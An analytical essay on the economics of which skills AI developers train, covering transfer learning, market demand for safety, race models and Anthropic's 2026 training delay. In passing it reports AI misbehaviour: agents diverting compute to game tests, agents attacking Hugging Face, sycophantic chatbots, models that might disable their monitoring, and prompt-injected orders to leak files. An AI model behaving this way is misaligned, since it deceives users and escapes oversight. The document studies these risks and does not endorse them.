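Some frontier models can do mathematics that very few customers need. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down at a point after a finite time. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge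 announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Ease of checking explains these results much better than demand. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). OpenAI also published a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that several other recent AI proofs came with Lean versions, although writing these had been extremely tedious until very recently. Lean proofs are also code, so a model trained in programming probably has an advantage in writing them.

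A defender of the demand explanation could reply that the proofs were cheap. OpenAI put the cost of its effort in the "millions of dollars", with about 10,000 agents at work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even $10 million would be less than four hours of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate. The company also used an unreleased model, presumably trained for many purposes. The proof is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI chose to use a model for a week than of why it built one. Still, a model can't prove such things unless its training has made it very good at mathematics, and customers' demand for proofs doesn't explain that.

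Prestige probably explains some of it. Gizmodo points out that the computing cost more than the prize. OpenAI started the project on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, which looks more like rivalry than a response to customers. But prestige can also bring in business. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) are good publicity for a company that was about to sell, or had just sold, shares to the public. A dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, though, left researchers wondering whether they could safely use developers' tools on unpublished work.

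Recruitment may also influence which capabilities companies build. Wilkins's *AI start-ups aggressively recruit mathematicians to advance artificial intelligence research* describes mathematicians leaving universities for AI companies that see mathematics as a key to better AI. A famous proof might help a company attract them, but there is little evidence of how much this affects which capabilities it trains.

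### Does practice in one field help in others?

An episode of OpenAI's podcast, *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, is billed as explaining "why you need math to reach AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If learning mathematics makes a model better at everything, a company could profit from it without selling proofs.

Experiments on small models give this some support. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition problems that included almost no programming. Its score on a basic coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They also trained another copy of the model on 5,000 ordinary conversation prompts, and a second model that had learned human preferences scored its answers.

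| Training | Mathematics test | Coding test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with answers checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with answers scored by a model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Conversation practice improved mathematics and coding about as much as mathematics practice did, and improved conversation much more. Based on these results, a developer seeking broad improvement would have no reason to concentrate on mathematics or code.

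Other experiments suggest that training in other fields helps coding more than training in coding helps other fields. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several attempted answers. Practice on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but practice on programs did little for mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), however, found that mathematics training often lowered coding scores. It also found that code training could make output so rigid that graders had trouble finding the answers to other questions.

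Some skills improve little without direct training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science improved with training in other fields, but logic, simulation and work with tables mostly needed direct training. The paper suggests this is because the models' earlier training had included a lot of text about the first three. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same for logic and puzzles.

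On present evidence, transfer is therefore a weak explanation for the emphasis on code. However, the experiments used small models and mostly short tests, and models may learn planning habits from long coding tasks that they don't learn from short ones. None of the experiments measured forecasting or advice, so they can't show whether training heavily on code also improves those skills.

### Using AI to build its successor

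Coding ability could also be valuable to a developer that never sold it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which models build and train their own successors. The company says it hasn't reached this stage and that reaching it isn't inevitable. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes closing the loop its core business plan in its prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

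By May 2026, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower. If the gain did amount to four times as much research labour, Tadepalli's formula would imply progress about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power.

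Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is still much weaker at deciding which problems are worth working on.

Given these figures, Anthropic would have a strong reason to train its models to code even if every customer left. That reason isn't necessarily independent of money, because a company that expects faster research to win it customers is responding to future demand. Investors are also funding AI self-improvement directly. The Information reports that investors put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, which hopes AI can build a system with the intelligence of "50,000 PhDs". They gave $50 million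 to Inherent, another company working on self-improvement.

The research motive can produce safety-relevant skills that few customers ask for. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power, although their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

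The same motive also increases the danger. Anthropic warns that if models develop unintended goals, the problem could grow as those models build their successors. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine its research, including its safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The theory that leaders simply want general intelligence is harder to test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't favour code over forecasting. Developers' purchases of music and photography data are weak evidence for the theory, because almost any purchase would fit it. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora in favour of coding and business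 products fits less well, since understanding video is presumably part of general intelligence too.

### Evidence from drug companies

Economists face the same difficulty with other products. If companies invent more in large markets, the markets may be large because the inventions attracted buyers. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies didn't cause.

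They divided drugs into 33 categories and estimated what share of its income each age group spent on each. They held those shares fixed and let only the groups' incomes change:

potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the drug × group's income)

Suppose people aged 30 to 60 spend 0.3% of their income on a certain kind of drug and everyone else spends 0.1%. If each group earns $500 billion, the potential market is $2 billion. If the middle-aged group's income rises to $600 billion and everyone else's falls to $400 billion, the market grows to $2.2 billion, even though each group still spends the same share of its income and no better drug has appeared.

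Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes with the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers aged, companies brought out more drugs for the middle-aged and fewer for the young. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4–6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. The effect looks large partly because actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the actual market.

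The results held up when Acemoglu and Linn accounted for public research funding and for the years of life lost to each disease. But when they left out antibiotics, or gave every category equal weight, the estimate for new non-generic drugs fell below 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that demand can cause innovation, but it is more about which kinds of drugs companies develop than how much research they do in total. Without controls for changes affecting all drugs over time, the estimate fell to about 0.2%, although other events in those decades may explain some of the drop. The equivalent for AI would be that customers influence which skills improve first more than they influence how fast AI advances.

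The size of the estimate doesn't carry over to AI. A drug developed for one disease rarely treats an unrelated one, while one AI model learns many skills at once. Drug companies also have patents, and they usually wait 10 to 15 years between research and approval. AI developers can respond to a new market within months, but competitors may catch up just as quickly, which reduces the reward for getting there first.

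### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test would be a change in demand unrelated to what models can do. One may have occurred in February 2026, when President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If demand shapes training, Anthropic should since have put less effort, relative to its rivals, into skills that mainly government customers want. Its purchases of training tasks would show whether it has, but they are secret.

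Several other observations would help:

- Customers need help with old banking software and phone apps, while AI researchers need code that trains models across thousands of chips. The kinds of coding task that developers buy would show which use matters more to them.
- Someone may find a cheap and reliable way to grade both management advice and ethical reasoning. If developers then trained heavily on both, ease of checking would have been the main obstacle. If they trained only on management advice, demand would matter too.
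- A developer could give copies of a large model equal amounts of practice at code, mathematics and office work, then test all of them on forecasting. A clear win for the coding copy would make transfer a much better explanation than it is now.
- Demand for coding agents could fall sharply while developers went on using them in their own research. If they kept buying as many coding tasks as before, today's customers were probably never the main reason.

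## Which safety-relevant skills do customers already pay for?

Customers will pay for some safety-relevant skills even if they don't worry about AI risk in general. A bank loses money if its AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account, so it will pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for an agent that refuses to help criminals rob a different bank. Economists would call the other bank's loss an externality, which is a cost that falls on people outside a deal. Buyers and sellers tend to neglect such costs unless someone makes them pay.

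Buyers also have to notice the harm. A misdirected payment shows up in the accounts, but a manager whose chatbot praised a bad plan may never connect the later losses with the chatbot. These two conditions suggest a rough sorting:

| Skill | Who suffers when a model lacks it | Private demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | The buyer | Strong |
| Resisting malicious inputs | The buyer and its customers | Strong |
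| Finding software flaws | The software's owner and users | Strong, except for software that nobody owns |
| Candour that users dislike | The user, often without noticing | Mixed |
| Foresight for the public | Everyone | Weak |
| Help with agreements between rivals | The rivals and outsiders | Weak where outsiders would gain most |
| Research on risks that fall on everyone | Everyone, including the developer | Partial |

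### Skills that protect the buyer

The evidence of customer demand is strongest for reliability. Agents first sold well to programmers, who can easily check the work, and AI developers insist on training tasks that resist reward hacking.

Trust seems to affect whether people will pay for AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an agent, but they didn't offer significantly more. The median offer was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. A developer can earn trust by making its model more reliable, but it may also gain some just by making the model sound confident.

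People will also pay to protect their privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to avoid human review rose to $15.24. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of a personalised AI service offered more than the theoretically best price for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak, though real labels can rarely guarantee that. These are features of a service more than skills of a model, but they show that buyers value protection when they are at risk themselves.

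An agent that reads emails or websites may find instructions hidden there by an attacker, such as an order to send out confidential files. The company using the agent would be harmed directly if it obeyed, so the company should want a model that ignores such instructions. Three-quarters of senior leaders at large companies told the consultancy KPMG that they worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But companies were adopting AI rapidly anyway, so executives who worry about these risks don't always insist on a safer product.

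Software companies were paying outsiders to report security flaws long before AI could find them, so a model that finds them well already has customers. Demand is weaker for checking the free software that volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use, because each company can leave the checking to the others. Criminals also want to find flaws, so a developer that sells this skill has to prevent them from using it.

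### Candour

People often rate a chatbot lower for being candid. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested how chatbots responded when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. A version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. Yet human users found the accurate version less respectful than the others and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

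Not everyone prefers flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, about 45% picked a neutral or challenging one over the sycophantic one.

Demand may also limit how much chatbots flatter their users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest money, and some of them talked to a chatbot first. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and weak evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. The researchers then tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

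These results fit together if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Developers would then have little reason to increase or reduce it. The present level may do less damage than many experts expect. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured whatever the person was inclined to do, but it still improved answers to questions that had a correct one and brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together.

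Businesses should be more willing to pay for candour. A company that uses a model to check contracts wants to hear about every problem, because it bears the cost of any the model misses.

### A market that pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how companies can be led to pay for safety because they worry about their own losses. In Tsoy's scenario, one developer sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

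An agency's cost per booking is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents if nobody adds to the basic safety training. The agency buys *k* batches of safety data, and the developer supplies *n*, counting the basic training as one batch. *n* has an exponent ρ between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suits the agency's work less well. A larger β means accidents fall faster as data increases.

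Each agency chooses *k* to make the following as large as possible:

−A × b / (k + n^ρ)^β − λk

The letter *A* stands for the profit an agency loses when its cost per booking rises by a dollar, and λ for the price of a batch. The agency keeps buying until the total reaches

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the developer has already supplied more than this, the agency buys nothing.

Suppose four agencies each take 70,000 bookings a year and offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). Accidents at first cost them $1 a booking, a batch of data costs $800, and β is 1. If one agency's cost rises by $1 a booking, it loses $70,000 directly and another $10,000 because its rivals expand, so *A* is 80,000. The best total number of batches is the square root of 80,000/800, or 10, which cuts accident costs to 10 cents a booking.

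Together, the four agencies would earn the most with only about 7 batches each. An agency that becomes safer wins business from the others, which earns money for that agency but not for the group. Tsoy therefore finds that competition pushes businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. In this example, the extra investment is good for customers, and once their gains are counted too, the best total is 10.6 batches.

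More competition can still reduce safety, because it also reduces profits. If eight agencies shared the same market, each would have fewer bookings to protect and would stop at about 8 batches.

In the basic model, the developer bears none of the accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer product. Suppose its batches cost $400 each, *n* of them are worth as much as √*n* of an agency's own batches, and the developer gets half of any gain when it bargains over fees.

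| Developer's batches | Added cost to the developer | Agencies' savings | Extra fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic training) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $1,200 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| 16 | $6,000 | $9,600 | $4,800 |

Sixteen batches would be best for the developer and agencies together, but the developer would lose $1,200 on them. It stops at four, where it makes $400. The agencies buy the rest themselves, so safety is the same in every row, but the bill is higher than necessary. If the developer charged by the token instead of a flat fee, it would stop at about three batches. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved business customers towards usage-based pricing, which in Tsoy's model slightly weakens a developer's reason to invest.

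The market does much worse when accidents hurt strangers. Suppose that, before any extra training, each booking also causes $3 of harm to people who have no dealings with the agencies. In an extension of Tsoy's model, the best total is then about 19 batches, but the agencies would still choose 10 unless the law made them pay for the rest of the harm.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It therefore supports the top rows of the sorting well but provides little evidence about the bottom ones.

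### When everyone shares the risk

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, centres on shared risk. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. This diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

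Each agent tries to maximise

m × profit + ψ log(1 + d/d₀)

The second part is its reward for diverting an amount *d* of capacity. A larger ψ makes diversion more attractive, while *d*₀ sets how quickly the reward levels off. The letter *m* is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster:

m = 1 − q(1 − r), where q = 1 − e^(−hD)

A disaster occurs with probability *q* and leaves everyone with only a share *r* of their income. This probability rises with *D*, the total diverted by all agents, at a rate set by *h*.

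When AI agents divert effort from useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because profit is part of an agent's objective, this gives the agent more reason to return to its job.

The risk of disaster weakens this discipline because it reduces expected profit without reducing the agent's reward for diversion. If agents expect widespread diversion, useful work seems less worthwhile to them, so they divert more. In one of Pinter's examples, where a disaster destroys 99% of income, the same economy has three possible outcomes, each with a chance of disaster given by the formula for *q*.

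| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 3% | 14% |
| 35% | 83% |
| 87% | 99% |

The middle outcome is unstable, so the economy would tend towards one of the others.

Pinter also lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. They buy some because diversion costs them money. But each firm is too small to affect the chance of disaster noticeably, so it ignores the protection its verification gives everyone else. If all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, people would be better off. Simply buying more verification wouldn't always help, because that raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable.

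Pinter asked four language models for plausible values to see how serious the problem might be now. Their twelve central assessments implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, and shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points. But in two of their 36 alternative scenarios, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%. Language models' guesses are weak evidence either way, and Pinter suggests estimating the values from data on what agents do.

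Tsoy and Pinter disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both models, companies pay to avoid their own losses but spend too little to prevent losses that fall on others. The practical question is how much AI risk resembles a bad answer from a travel chatbot and how much resembles a disaster that hits every firm at once.

### Would markets supply the rest anyway?

Forethought describes several ways to speed up applications that markets are slow to provide. For forecasting, people worried about AI risk could collect examples of good predictions and serious mistakes, design tests, or make existing tools easier to use. They could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for the work. One group can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often requires many parties to agree. In March 2025, Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on threats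 to humanity's survival should make such tools a focus.

Forecasting and negotiation already have many paying customers. Investors want to know which companies will succeed, politicians want to know which policies will be popular, and firms negotiate mergers. A donor's money may therefore only replace a company's, as Forethought accepts, but the market might take a year or two to adjust. A donor could also choose work with few commercial buyers, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. A successful demonstration might persuade companies to take over the funding.

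The objection is fairly convincing for general skills. If investors' money leads a developer to train a model that forecasts well, governments and the public can probably use that model too. The objection is less convincing for particular uses. An investor will pay most for a forecast that nobody else has, while a public warning is valuable because everyone can read it. A warning worth $10 to each of 100 million people is worth $1 billion in total, but once it is published, hardly anyone has to pay for it. Forecasting doesn't appear among the training purchases described in Epoch AI's interviews, which suggests that private demand hasn't yet done much to develop even the general skill.

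Agreements between rivals have a similar problem. Forethought imagines AI inspectors that could check whether countries were complying with a treaty without leaking those countries' secrets. The customers would be a few governments, and the system would be of little use to either side unless both trusted it. A tool built for company mergers might provide some of the negotiating skill, but probably not the ability to inspect.

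The developer itself is one important private customer for research on shared risks, because it needs models it can trust in its own work. But its owners can lose only what the company is worth. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its stock-market listing, would bear at most 15% of the loss. They therefore have a financial reason to pay for this research, but a much smaller one than the public has.

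### Does reliability make AI safer?

A more reliable model causes less harm per task, but customers will also give it more tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Fixing them should therefore speed up adoption.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one out of 1,000 tasks and customers give it a million tasks, so it makes 1,000 mistakes. A better version makes half as many mistakes per task, but customers give it three million tasks, so the total rises to 1,500. Whether this is worse depends on who would otherwise have done the extra two million tasks. If people would have done them and made a serious mistake in one out of 500, they would have made 4,000 mistakes, while the agent makes 1,000. So for ordinary errors, greater reliability can make the world safer even as AI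 spreads.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to disasters that become more likely as companies hand more work to AI. In another of Pinter's examples, firms install about 16% more AI capacity than is best for people because they ignore the risk it adds for everyone. Expansion isn't always harmful, since Pinter also constructs a two-industry case in which more AI in one industry reduces total diversion. But a company that trusts its agents may stop checking their work or give them access to more important systems, and a rare failure would then do more damage.

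Reliability in everyday work is also poor evidence of how a model will behave in rare situations. A model might process a million invoices correctly and still behave badly when it has a chance to disable its own monitoring. Following instructions can increase the danger if they come from a criminal. It makes sense to count reliability as a safety-relevant skill when it helps people catch or prevent serious failures, such as when a model reports that it couldn't finish a task. If it mainly lets a company remove human checks, its first effect is to make wider use of AI profitable.

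## Can one developer favour safety-relevant skills on its own?

When customers pay too little for a protective skill, a developer could still train it at its own expense. It could also hold back a profitable skill that it considers dangerous. The argument against doing either is that the developer would lose sales and could then afford less computing power for its next model. Researchers who want to work on the best models would leave, and officials would listen less to a company that had fallen behind. Rivals would sell the skill it held back, so the world would end up with much the same capabilities, built by companies that worry less about the danger.

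In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's warning that one developer pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe".

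Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause would have let the company lower its protections if competitors weren't matching them. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

The argument is much stronger against holding back a skill than against adding one. If Anthropic stopped improving Claude's coding, many customers could switch to Codex, and the world would have about as much automated programming as before. But rivals could not undo Anthropic's work if it trained Claude to forecast well, though Anthropic would give up whatever else the same staff and chips could have achieved.

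### Why acting alone might still work

Favouring safety-relevant skills can take little away from a developer's other research. Anthropic had about $6.5 billion for research and other computing in the first half of 2026, and 1% of that is $65 million. Practice tasks usually cost at most $2,000 each, and training on each one takes another $2,400 of computing power, so $65 million would pay for almost 15,000 tasks. Mercor used only 1,928 to raise a model's success rate from 16% to 27%. In Tadepalli's formula, taking 1% of computing power away from other research slows progress by about 0.45%, or less than two days a year. Taking 5% away slows it by about eight days a year.

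The developer would need both money and a good way to grade forecasts or policy advice. But a modest programme of this kind would cost far less than giving up 30% of sales, which Anthropic could afford for six months but probably not for several years.

A leading company can also give up part of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has many times sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Amodei also thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which leaves little lead to give up.

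Rivals may copy a careful company instead of exploiting its caution. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. However, a framework costs a company far less than a pause, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

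Amodei calls the hoped-for process a "Race to the Top" and thinks recruitment drives much of it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers.

Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence at the same time, which pushes others to race too. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

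Experiments and theory offer some evidence that caution spreads, though recklessness seems to spread too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that care only about profit and share the risk of a disaster. In one equilibrium, companies with equally capable models both pause while the models are only slightly more advanced than safety research can handle, but both race if the models get too far ahead. This suggests that restraint is easier to sustain before the danger has grown.

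### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that must divide resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it leaves less for safety and so raises the risk of "doom". They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom harms every company, whichever one causes it.

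A much simpler race than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how these incentives work. Each of *N* equal companies spends a share *x* of its resources on speed. Its chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and the chance of doom is whatever share the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner, and doom costs every company 10. A company's expected payoff is then

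10 × (its chance of winning) × (1 − *x*) − 10 × (overall chance of doom)

If every company makes its best choice given what the others do, each one chooses

*x* = (*N* − 1) / (3*N* − 1)

| Companies | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −1.4 |
| 10 | 31% | −2.4 |

The race becomes riskier as more companies join it. When there are two, each has an even chance of winning, so its own caution does a lot to protect it. If one of ten companies becomes more careful, it is still exposed to the risks the other nine take, and it becomes less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes the race riskier.

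They also find a critical number of companies above which the race continues even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the simplified version, five companies would each get 0 if nobody raced, instead of −1.4. But if only one quits, the other four carry on with a 27% chance of doom, and the company that quit has an expected payoff of −2.7. Dziuda says in UChicago Harris (2026) that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This may help explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology, ask for regulation and still invest billions in it.

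A credible promise to go slower can change what rivals do. Suppose one of two companies binds itself to spend only 10% on speed. Its rival then faces less pressure and does best by cutting its own share from 20% to about 15%, and the chance of doom falls from 20% to 13%. Both companies gain, though the rival gains much more. The careful company's expected payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.2, and its rival's rises to 3.8.

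The promise has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed, the first company would do better by raising its own share to 18%. Anthropic's old pause commitment was hardly binding, since it had an escape clause. Companies in the simplified race also get no reward for finishing early, so the model probably exaggerates how much a rival would slow down.

The economists find that giving every company more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they then have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests that policymakers might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

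A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, according to UChicago Harris, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful. The paper finds these benefits only in some circumstances, and a public project would also add another competitor. In the simplified race, if it joined two companies and spent only 5% on speed, each company would raise its own share spent on speed from 20% to 21%, and the chance of doom would fall only from 20% to about 19%.

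### One careful company or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares one company's restraint with a common rule. In Gan's main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable. It takes them 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a company uses a different share *x*, the number of months *T* follows from

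2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

Halving the share to 25% lengthens the time from 18 months to only about 22. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the slower company has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

The common rule that would be best for the three companies together takes 69 months. By the formula, that means using only about 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Gan did not estimate the 75% but assumed it, borrowing the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

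Most of the pressure to race in this model comes from the commercial prize. A racing company will delay another month only if doing so removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks. Impatience and the company's neglect of harm to its rivals explain only 0.75 of those points, and the desire to win the prize explains the rest.

Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan studies speed and safety effort, not which skills an AI model learns. Gan's model also leaves sales to customers out of the companies' goals. A company that trained forecasting alongside coding might barely slow down, and if so, these models give little reason against doing so.

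### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* separated what one company could do from what needed cooperation. Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access by itself, but limits on the pace of AI would require the industry to coordinate, with government support. On November 30, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, Anthropic announced that it had also slowed down on its own, in several ways:

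- It delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also limited the use of one frontier model inside the company.
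- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable.
- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models for users) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland is estimating its effect on when dangerous AI will arrive.

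The effect is so small largely because other research continues. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic hasn't paused smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. If most progress comes from better methods, as Kaplan argues, a company can keep advancing while it waits to start a large training run.

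A short pause can be harmful if it comes at the wrong time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the company then moves through later stages faster and spends less time exposed to the risks of each. But while it waits, it remains exposed to the dangers of its current model. In the paper's main example, a pause lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later.

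The 14-day wait could matter more than the delay in pretraining. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic maintained the wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei recommends that laws require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

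Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for post-training anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Another commenter argued that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, including moving many researchers to safety work. The evaluators inside the company may eventually be able to settle the question.

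Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the listing price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added well over $200 billion to its value. This suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. One day's trading can't show that they welcomed it, because share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic's had been volatile. Existing Claude models stayed on sale, so customers had no immediate reason to leave.

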